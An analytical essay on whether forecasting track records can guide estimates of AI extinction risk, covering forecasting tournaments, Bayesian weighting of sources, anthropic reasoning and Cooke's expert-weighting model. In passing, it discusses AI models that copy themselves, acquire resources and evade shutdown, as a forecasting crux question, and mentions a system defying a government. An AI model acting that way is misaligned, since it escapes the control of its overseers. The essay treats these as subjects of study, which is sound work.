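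The institute had hoped to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best single question could be expected to narrow a gap of around 25 percentage points by about one. One promising question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If it did, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. But they gave this only a 1 percent chance of happening, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

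Some of the remaining disagreement is about timing. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including the death of half of humanity, the worried group put the probability at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30. The rest may be about how fragile the world is in general. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which would be surprising if their views rested mainly on knowledge of AI.

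Track records on AI's effects on society are short, but they suggest that skill at predicting the technology doesn't carry over very well to predicting those effects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. He also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, neither of which happened to the extent he feared. Similarly, the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI labs and computing power by the middle of 2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

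Nardo's list of claims is one person's selection, but Nardo counts those forecasters' record as "ours", so the selection is unlikely to be hostile. Most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, so a listener might reasonably adjust forecasts of those abilities upwards, but the same adjustment would have made Kokotajlo's forecasts of social harm less accurate.

### Larsen's case against the superforecasters

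In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that superforecasters' views on AI risk should barely change anyone's mind. He thinks there are four good reasons to defer to someone. The person may have a visible track record in exactly the subject at issue, or belong to a field that strongly selects for true beliefs, such as mathematics. They may keep making arguments that the listener can see are correct, or they may be honest and much cleverer than the listener.

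Larsen thinks superforecasters fail on all four. They have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, and becoming a superforecaster is much less selective than becoming a mathematician. Those he has talked to were smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI. They mostly argued from base rates, for example that new technologies have rarely threatened anyone with extinction. A former Metaculus employee agreed with him, and recalled that professional forecasters were often barely aware of the arguments for AI risk and not interested in them. These are anecdotes from people who already disagreed with the forecasters, but the complaint is specific enough to check against the forecasters' written reasons.

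The best reply to Larsen is that nobody has the record he asks for. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do, how governments regulate them and how fast people adopt them, and no one's forecasts have been tested on all three together. On this view, a "domain expert" in such a field is often just someone with strong opinions about something complicated. Knowing how quickly AI systems reach top scores on benchmarks is less relevant to judging extinction risk than Larsen supposes.

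Larsen's critic also accused him of circular reasoning, because he used his own idea of good reasoning about AI to dismiss people who reason differently. Larsen agreed that he was doing this but denied that it was circular, because he thinks one good reason to defer to people is that their arguments seem correct to you. He thinks the real disagreement is about which base rate to use. He compares advanced AI to the arrival of a new, smarter species, whereas a superforecaster is more likely to compare it to earlier technologies.

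Larsen is right that a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of good judgment about AI. But if a record counts only for the exact subject it covers, his own group's success in predicting AI capabilities doesn't support its views on extinction either. He would then have to rely on his arguments, which only help listeners who can follow them. By his standard, a council member who can't follow them has nobody to defer to on this question, and no reason to prefer Larsen to the superforecasters.

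He also doubted that superforecasters would have made sensible predictions about real-world effects such as revenue, and said he knew of no systematic attempt. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is one such attempt, and its superforecasters did expect too little revenue. Todd beat most of the panel on benchmarks, but that accuracy didn't obviously carry over to revenue. He forecast $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may turn out too high.

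### Habits that work for a year

Superforecasters could be very good at near-term questions and still have learned the wrong lessons for judging long-term AI risk. Sempere notes that forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, which nobody can do many times with questions that take decades to resolve. The rule "Things will change more slowly than you think" works well for the next six months but may mislead forecasters about the next thirty years. They may not know which of their intuitions come from that rule.

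His clearest example is a disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2 percent every year, and another says 0.1 percent. There is an 82 percent chance that the disaster won't happen in the first ten years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score. If the disaster comes in year 50, the logarithmic penalties add up to about 7 bits for the first forecaster and 10 for the second. Anyone who chose between them by score in the first few decades would probably have picked the wrong one.

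Choosing forecasters for their short-term accuracy can favour people who discount rare disasters, even when the scoring is fair. That is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that the estimates are too low. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent because the true figure is 0.1 percent will build up the same record as one who says it because they discount rare disasters.

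People regarded as excellent forecasters also disagree with each other. Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects much more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Anyone who cites "what the best forecasters think" about AI risk is therefore choosing which forecasters to cite.

In March 2022, three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Four years later, Sarma and colleagues still call extending track-record methods to long horizons an open problem.

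### Why good forecasters have underestimated AI

Alexander writes that techniques that work in every other field seem to fail on AI, and that top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. How much that should affect anyone's view of their risk estimates depends on why they underestimated it.

Reliance on past rates of change explains a good deal of the underestimation, because a forecaster who starts from them will guess too low whenever the pace picks up. Todd made a version of this mistake when he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. But extending the latest trend worked well in the 2022 tournament, and many people used it successfully for 2025. So the problem may be less the use of past rates than measuring them over too long a period.

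Superforecasters' limited technical knowledge probably contributed to their errors on AI in 2022, since domain experts did better. It can't be the main cause, because AI researchers were off by decades in their forecasts on famous mathematical problems, a subject close to their own field. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the expert panel also expected AI to manage long software tasks sooner than the experts did, though they presumably still had less technical knowledge.

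AI progress sped up in 2024, so some of the later errors reflect a change that few people could have been sure of at the time. But forecasters had already underestimated benchmark progress in 2022, and the 5 percent chance they gave a Millennium Prize solution in the summer of 2026 came long after the speedup.

The list may also contain fewer independent failures than it appears to, because a few surprises about language models can cause dozens of benchmark misses. The failures come from roughly four occasions: the benchmark forecasts of 2021, the 2022 tournament, the panel's first rounds in 2025 and the Millennium Prize forecast. If forecasters were equally likely to be too high or too low each time, all four would be too low one time in 16. People also remember these occasions because the forecasts failed.

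Some evidence supports the experts who told Alexander that there is no anomaly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls most of the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks pretty good, with cybersecurity the one exception. Forecasts in the early Metaculus tournament showed no overall bias, and forecasters have so far been right about GDP and employment.

Forecasters probably have a modest tendency to underestimate AI on capability questions, which people who follow the subject closely have partly corrected. The pattern is inconsistent, but it occurs too often to be entirely bad luck.

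If the errors came mainly from misjudging the pace of progress, the extinction estimates may need only a small correction. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI and its domain experts gave 2046, though only nine domain experts answered. If the superforecasters adopted the earlier date, and risk built up evenly from then until 2100, they would count 54 years of risk instead of 40. Their extinction estimate would rise from 0.38 percent to about 0.5 percent, still far below the experts' 3 percent.

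If the cause is a habit of relying on base rates, the error could be much larger, because the low extinction estimates depend on the same habit. We can't estimate how much larger from benchmark results, because they don't show whether AI is better compared to earlier technologies or to a new species.

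## What a record can show about an event that has never happened

Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, because it can happen at most once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. Anyone able to check them will find that humanity has survived so far, so each passing year seems to support the sceptics.

Broadening the definition of disaster beyond extinction doesn't help much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent were estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines such a catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Survivors of a collapse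 couldn't confirm that it met this definition until a million years had passed.

### How much a quiet decade counts

Suppose that each group's probability is spread evenly over the 76 years from 2024 to 2100. If the total probability is *p*, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is

(1 − *p*)^(10/76).

The probability of ten uneventful years is 97.1 percent on the worried group's view and 99.98 percent on the sceptics'. Ten such years therefore favour the sceptics by only 1.03 to 1. A listener who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now put the worried group's chance of being right at 49.3 percent instead of 50.

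Suppose a worried group puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and sceptics put it near zero. Reaching 2100 safely would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, and a listener who started at even odds would still give the worried group a 44 percent chance of being right. The fact that we are still here after years of predictions of doom is therefore almost no evidence against a 20 percent forecast.

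The even spread is unrealistic, because both groups expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The table shows how the result changes if a warner's risk falls earlier or later, while the sceptics' 0.12 percent stays evenly spread.

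| The warner's forecast | Chance of ten uneventful years | How strongly they count against the warner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, all of it after the first ten years | 100% | Not at all |
| 20 percent, spread evenly to 2100 | 97.1% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 20 percent, three quarters of it in the first ten years | 85% | 1.18 to 1 |
| 20 percent, all of it in the first ten years | 80% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 90 percent within ten years | 10% | 10 to 1 |

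Survival can never count against the 20 percent forecast by more than 1.25 to 1, however the 20 percent is spread, because the warner always gave survival at least an 80 percent chance. Someone who gives 90 percent within a decade risks much more of their reputation. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast about nanotechnology was close to this kind, and its failure is real evidence against how he reasoned then.

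Repeated modest warnings can also add up to evidence against the person who makes them. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, and says the same at the start of each of the following four decades. Their forecasts imply a 33 percent chance that all five decades pass without one. If that happens, the evidence favors someone who gave no chance of catastrophe over them by about 3 to 1.

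A year without a catastrophe is evidence of safety only if the danger was present that year. If the risk comes from AI that nobody has built yet, the years before it exists provide about as much evidence as the safety record of a reactor that nobody has switched on. A few uneventful years with such systems in wide use would be much more informative than decades without them.

### Survivors looking back

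Survival should arguably count for even less. People estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from how often these have struck in the past, but no one could find in their own history a catastrophe that had killed all possible observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) therefore conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

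Suppose that 1 of 1,000 safe planets loses its inhabitants, and 900 of 1,000 dangerous planets do. The survivors on both kinds of planet look back on a history in which this never happened to them. Those on the 100 surviving dangerous planets would be badly wrong to conclude from that history that their planet was safe, which is the problem Ćirković and colleagues describe.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas argues that there is no such bias. Someone might think so because, in the planets example, 999 safe planets are inhabited and only 100 dangerous ones are, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind they live on should still bet about 10 to 1 on safe. The forum post *against anthropic shadow* also argues against correcting risk estimates for the effect, though its writer is extremely uncertain.

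The critics seem to be right that survival counts against someone who confidently predicted extinction by a date that has passed. If a pill's label gives it a 90 percent chance of killing whoever takes it, someone who takes it and wakes up well has good reason to doubt the label. This is true even though they could not have lived to see the other result. If survivors could not treat their survival as evidence, even a confident forecast of imminent extinction could never count against the person who made it.

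The dispute hardly matters for the 20 percent forecast, because one side would say that ten years without the event favour the sceptics by 1.03 to 1, and the other would say that they don't favour anyone.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and other systems might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 came.

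People still disagree about whether that showed that the repairs worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Those who think it was exaggerated point to countries and small businesses that prepared much less and also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places depended less on old software or used products that others had already fixed. Both sides could be partly right, since engineers did find real faults but some of the money may still have been wasted.

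One of the sceptics in the 2023 project cited the Year 2000 problem as an example of theories "that will likely have little bearing on reality". It is a poor example, because the lack of a disaster is consistent with both a false alarm and a real danger that people averted. Suppose someone warns that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if nobody acts and 1 percent if people do. People act, and no disaster follows. That outcome had a 99 percent chance if the warning was right and nearly 100 percent if there was never any danger, so it barely favours either view.

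In 2000, people could compare those who had prepared for the Y2K bug with those who hadn't. If the world heeds the warnings about AI, there will be no second world that ignored them to compare it with.

The worried group's estimates depended partly on whether people would heed warnings. Six of its eleven members lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six gave the response of governments and the public as a reason. One of them went from 60 percent to 30 percent. If the century ends safely, that person could say that the warnings worked, and it would be hard to show otherwise.

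Other forecasts help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies came to use "Moore's law" as a shared timetable, as Sarma and colleagues recount. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace.

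Sarma and colleagues think forecasts about AI can work in the same way, by drawing money and talented people into the field. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment and slow progress. But a warning can also speed up progress, because anyone who says AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous is also telling investors that it will soon be powerful.

A forecast that helped make itself come true should still count as correct, but it is weaker evidence of foresight, especially when the forecaster runs the company that did the work. A chief executive who correctly predicts when a product will be ready may have no special insight into how governments will respond to it.

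### The argument against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In a democracy, they say, a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification. They argue that a probability can justify a restriction only if there are good grounds for it, and that there are none for these probabilities.

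An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20 percent. There is no such group, or reference class, for human extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

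Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and it is still worth estimating. That is a good reason to estimate such risks, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

Scientists can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact although nobody has ever recorded one. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nothing similar exists for AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, lists ways humanity might survive. One can then estimate the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these to get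 the chance of doom. With four ways to survive, a 50 percent chance of failure for each gives a 6 percent chance of doom, and 90 percent for each gives 66 percent. Nobody can check which inputs are right, and if the list leaves out a way to survive, the answer will be too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters without past cases or a theory are guessing, and that their guesses are very far apart. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

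Hickman replies that a crowd's estimate can be useful because of how it changes. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, when some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of a crowd responding to news, but the question had an answer within three months. If a crowd's estimate of extinction risk rose in the same way, nobody could tell whether the crowd was learning or just getting more nervous.

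Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecast that the forecaster can't explain. Someone with an excellent record on elections, they say, would not convince us that aliens were about to land. They also argue that no realistic record could show whether a forecaster overestimates tiny risks.

Their thought experiment compares two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Showing reliably that the unrestricted forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

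Those numbers depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 questions are enough. A simpler check works for someone who says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million. If 1 percent were right, about five of the events in 500 such independent questions should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 0.7 percent. So a general tendency to exaggerate small risks can be detected, though it takes a lot of questions. The first objection is much harder to answer, because a person could be perfectly calibrated on 500 rare events and still be badly wrong about AI.

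Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both reasons are plausible. They also argue, less convincingly, that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. Someone torn equally between 0.1 percent and 10 percent should report the average, about 5 percent. That is the right number for a cost-benefit analysis, even though it may look inflated.

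When the tournament's AI questions were resolved, the domain experts had forecast them better than the superforecasters had. This counts against the essay's advice that people who give these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts tend to forecast worse.

The essay concludes that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development because they are likely to increase the risk. A commenter asked how anyone could know that restrictions are likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The essay had already put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Hickman makes the related point that words like "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer.

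Another commenter raised a problem that affects low estimates as much as high ones. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. A low estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe may similarly depend on a lot of safety work being done. It is also hard to say what "no safety work" would mean for AI, because companies need their products to do what customers want.

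Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one's estimate of the probability of extinction deserves authority just because it is a number or because the forecaster is good at predicting other things. But they haven't shown that officials can avoid judging the risk. The probability at which a government should act is a separate question.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

If forecasts of extinction can't be scored, perhaps people can agree on earlier events that would make extinction more or less likely. That was the purpose of the 2023 project, which its organisers called an adversarial collaboration.

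Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite groups met on video calls and had to summarise each other's views. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did.

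The organisers then calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A question about an event that would alarm everyone has little value if they are almost sure the event won't happen.

A person's estimate today limits how much they can expect to change their mind, because it should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent therefore can't give more than a 10 percent chance that it will later be 1 percent.

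It is easy to give probabilities that contradict each other. Hickman imagines a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a huge cyberattack that uses AI at 1 percent, and who would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But 1 percent of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting estimate. The slip helps Hickman's case for numbers, because nobody would have noticed it if the person had only said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

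The question about METR and self-copying AI was the best one for bringing the groups together, but its answer could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The worried group gave the event it asked about a 25 percent chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 1 percent.

Several often-debated questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether AI would speed up US economic growth and whether it would write academic articles and popular apps on its own. The worried group cared more about questions on whether researchers could make AI reliably follow human intentions, while the sceptics cared more about questions on lethal technologies and actual harm.

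One question was whether AI would solve new mathematics problems by 2030. The worried group gave this a 10 percent chance, and the sceptics, who were less worried about extinction, gave it 20 percent. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so the answer is very probably yes, and the sceptics came closer. But by both groups' own answers, this result should hardly change the estimated risk of catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 percent if AI solved such problems and 0.10 percent if it didn't, and the worried group's was slightly lower if it did.

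The sceptics' most valuable question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, and a similar question about respected safety researchers ranked near the top for the worried group. Each group can reasonably expect its peers to respond to new evidence, but a listener can't learn much about which group to believe from the fact that each trusts its own side.

The project was small, and its organisers had chosen people who disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants. Most forecasts on cruxes took about ten minutes each. The answers also show only how people think they would react. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people may picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who fears AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically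 meets the criteria. Hinton and LeCun have already disagreed in this way about the break-in at Hugging Face.

In a related project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to write better questions by first interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would noticeably change their estimate of the risk of extinction. They could then say what would matter next if one of those events happened, which produces a branching tree.

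The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters judged how much the answers would change their minds, and the researchers compared 13 selected questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

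The ninefold increase starts from a very small number, so the result is still small. On a scale where 100 percent means learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction, the best question from the platforms scored 0.28 percent and the best from the interviews scored 6.34 percent. The interview question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and draw an ineffective response. People would learn a lot from the answer, but only after a disaster, and policymakers would want to know sooner. The method also took a great deal of work, and only eight people judged the questions, so the comparison could easily come out differently next time.

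### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasts without using the outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median answer. The closer they get, the more they win. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give an example of how rewarding forecasters for agreement could go wrong. Three people must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, by all copying 100 million from a quick search, or by all doing careful modelling and saying 500 million. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, and expects careful work to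 lead to the same answer, the other two can only win by doing it as well.

The researchers tested the method on ten questions that would soon have answers, on topics including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to ordinary scoring against the outcome, reciprocal scoring against a panel of superforecasters, or no scoring. On a scale where lower is better, the median person got −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with none. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, at −0.51 against −0.61.

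They then asked two teams of twelve strong forecasters how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The policies' true effects will never be known exactly. Scott Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) that the teams' estimates were close to each other and that their ranking of the policies seemed roughly right to him. But he noted that the agreement might not mean much, because both teams could have found the same leading study and repeated its results.

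Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to leave out information that the other team probably doesn't have. The researchers propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. That works for facts that people find independently, but it doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that everyone shares.

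The successful test doesn't show whether reciprocal scoring works for extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were good at the ten questions, scoring −0.87, so anyone who predicted their answers well would also get close to the truth. Nobody knows whether any panel is good at estimating extinction. If two teams share a bias, reciprocal scoring will reward the people who share it most closely.

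The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, and its results are now public. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants may start from the published medians and make small changes. Someone who expects the other team to do this can score well by submitting a number close to the superforecasters' published 0.38 percent.

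## Setting the weight: combining a record with other grounds for trust

When two sources disagree, a listener who knows how their earlier forecasts turned out has to decide how far to lean towards one of them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in, turns the two records into odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to it)

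If A gave an outcome a 40 percent chance, B gave it 10 percent, and it happened, a listener who started out undecided between them should now put the odds at 4 to 1 that A is the better guide to questions of this kind.

### One surprise or four

Based on the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published for the 2022 tournament, the ratio in favour of the domain experts over the superforecasters was 2.3 on MATH, 3.5 on MMLU, 2.2 on QuALITY and 3.7 on the Mathematical Olympiad. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, gives the 65 to 1 mentioned earlier. Treating the results as one surprise is closer to the truth and gives a ratio between roughly 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

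Suppose the superforecasters now give a 10 percent chance that AI will reach some score on a new benchmark, and the experts give 30 percent.

| How the listener treats the four results | Odds for the experts | Weight on the experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1 to 1 | 50% | 20% |
| As one surprise, at the lowest ratio | 2.2 to 1 | 68% | 23.7% |
| As one surprise, at the highest ratio | 3.7 to 1 | 79% | 25.8% |
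| As four independent results | 65 to 1 | 98% | 29.7% |

Going from 3.7 to 65 multiplies the odds by 17 but raises the forecast by only 4 points. The inflated figure does more harm when new evidence arrives. If the next big surprise favours the superforecasters by 4 to 1, a listener who had favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1 becomes roughly undecided, while one who had favoured them by 65 to 1 still does so by 16 to 1.

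Weighting can't correct an error that both groups share. The combined forecast always lies between 10 and 30 percent, even though both groups underestimated progress on all four benchmarks. The ratios also date from 2022, and superforecasters have since raised their forecasts, so a listener today should move the odds partway back towards even.

Despite these problems, there is a good mathematical reason to weight sources by past success, as Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) propose. A listener can start by giving two sources equal weight, then update the weights by Bayes' rule after every question. The probability the listener gives to the whole series of outcomes is then the average of the probabilities the two sources gave it. That average is at least half the better source's probability, and halving a probability adds one bit to the logarithmic penalty. The listener's total penalty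 is therefore at most one bit more than the better source's, however long the series is and whether or not the questions are independent. Over the four benchmarks, taken one after another, the experts' penalties add up to 9.0 bits and the superforecasters' to 15.0, while the listener's would have added up to 9.9.

### The same odds applied to extinction

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Weighting the two equally gives 1.7 percent, odds of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor give 2.4 percent, and odds of 65 to 1 give almost 3 percent. These weights don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about AI or that we should simply take the experts' number.

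But the odds came from benchmark scores, and in the same tournament accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to people's extinction estimates. A listener has to allow for the chance that the experts' advantage doesn't carry over. Suppose there is a one in four chance that whichever group is better on benchmarks is also better on extinction, and that otherwise the benchmarks are irrelevant. The weight on the experts is then

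¼ × 79% + ¾ × 50% ≈ 57%,

and the combined estimate is 1.9 percent, barely above the 1.7 that equal weights give. The one in four is a guess, and nobody has data that could replace it.

The averaging method matters more here than the record. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 1.1 percent for the same two groups. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to doing this for rare, important events. If one expert says 3 percent and another says 0.0000001 percent, the plain average is 1.5 percent and the log-odds average is about 0.0006 percent. The post argues that a decision-maker should give much more weight to the possibility that the first expert has good reasons than to the possibility that the second does.

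That seems right for decisions, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever gives the highest estimate. Anyone with half the weight can push a plain average to at least 25 percent by giving an estimate of 50 percent. The listener should therefore set the weights before hearing the estimates.

### Cooke's classical model

People who assess nuclear and public health risks have weighted experts by test results for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published estimates from experts that differed widely (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts on questions with known answers. Analysts have since used his "classical model" for reactor safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for estimating the social cost of carbon.

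Analysts ask each expert two sets of questions. The ones they care about have no known answer. The test questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. One test question, quoted by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.) For each question the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of missing on either side. The expert's weight is then proportional to

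*C* × *I* if *C* reaches a cutoff, and 0 otherwise.

*C* measures calibration. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. On ten questions such an expert should miss the range about once. The chance of three or more misses is 7 percent, of four or more 1 percent, and of five or more 0.2 percent. The full test also uses the middle estimates, so that four intervals should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers:

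*C* = Prob(χ² ≥ 2*M* Σ *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*))

Here *M* is the number of test questions, *p* is the share of answers that should fall in each interval, *s* is the share that did, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

*I* measures informativeness, which is how tightly the expert concentrates the probability. For one question it is

Σ *p* ln(*p* ÷ *r*),

where *r* is the fraction of the whole plausible range that each interval takes up. Analysts average this over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over everything scores 0.

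Within a study, *I* typically varies by a factor of about three between experts, while *C* varies by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving more precise estimates. For example, an expert with *C* = 0.5 and *I* = 1 gets 97 percent of the weight against one with *C* = 0.005 and *I* = 3.

Oddly, an expert with more accurate estimates can score lower for calibration. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine two experts who give identical ranges on ten questions and differ only in four middle estimates, which the first gets exactly right. The first scores 0.39 for calibration and the second 0.83, because exact hits all count as falling in the same interval, which upsets the expected pattern. Hanea and Nane sensibly advise against reading much into such a difference.

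Cooke's test can fail every source, and often does, whereas Bayes' rule only compares sources with each other. About three quarters of the 530 experts in recent studies would fail Cooke's test at the usual 5 percent level.

### Whether unequal weights are worth the trouble

Analysts can rarely check the method on the questions they care about, since those seldom get answers, so they set the weights with some of the test questions and score the result on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison and found the same in 42 of 49 studies, which would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good. Cooke invented the method he is testing, but he has published the data.

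The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled each panel's answers at random to create imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times per panel. If luck explained all the differences, about 2 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, but 20 did. So some experts really are better calibrated than others, at least on the test questions.

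Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first critic to ask how the method performs on fresh questions. Leaving out one question at a time, he found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

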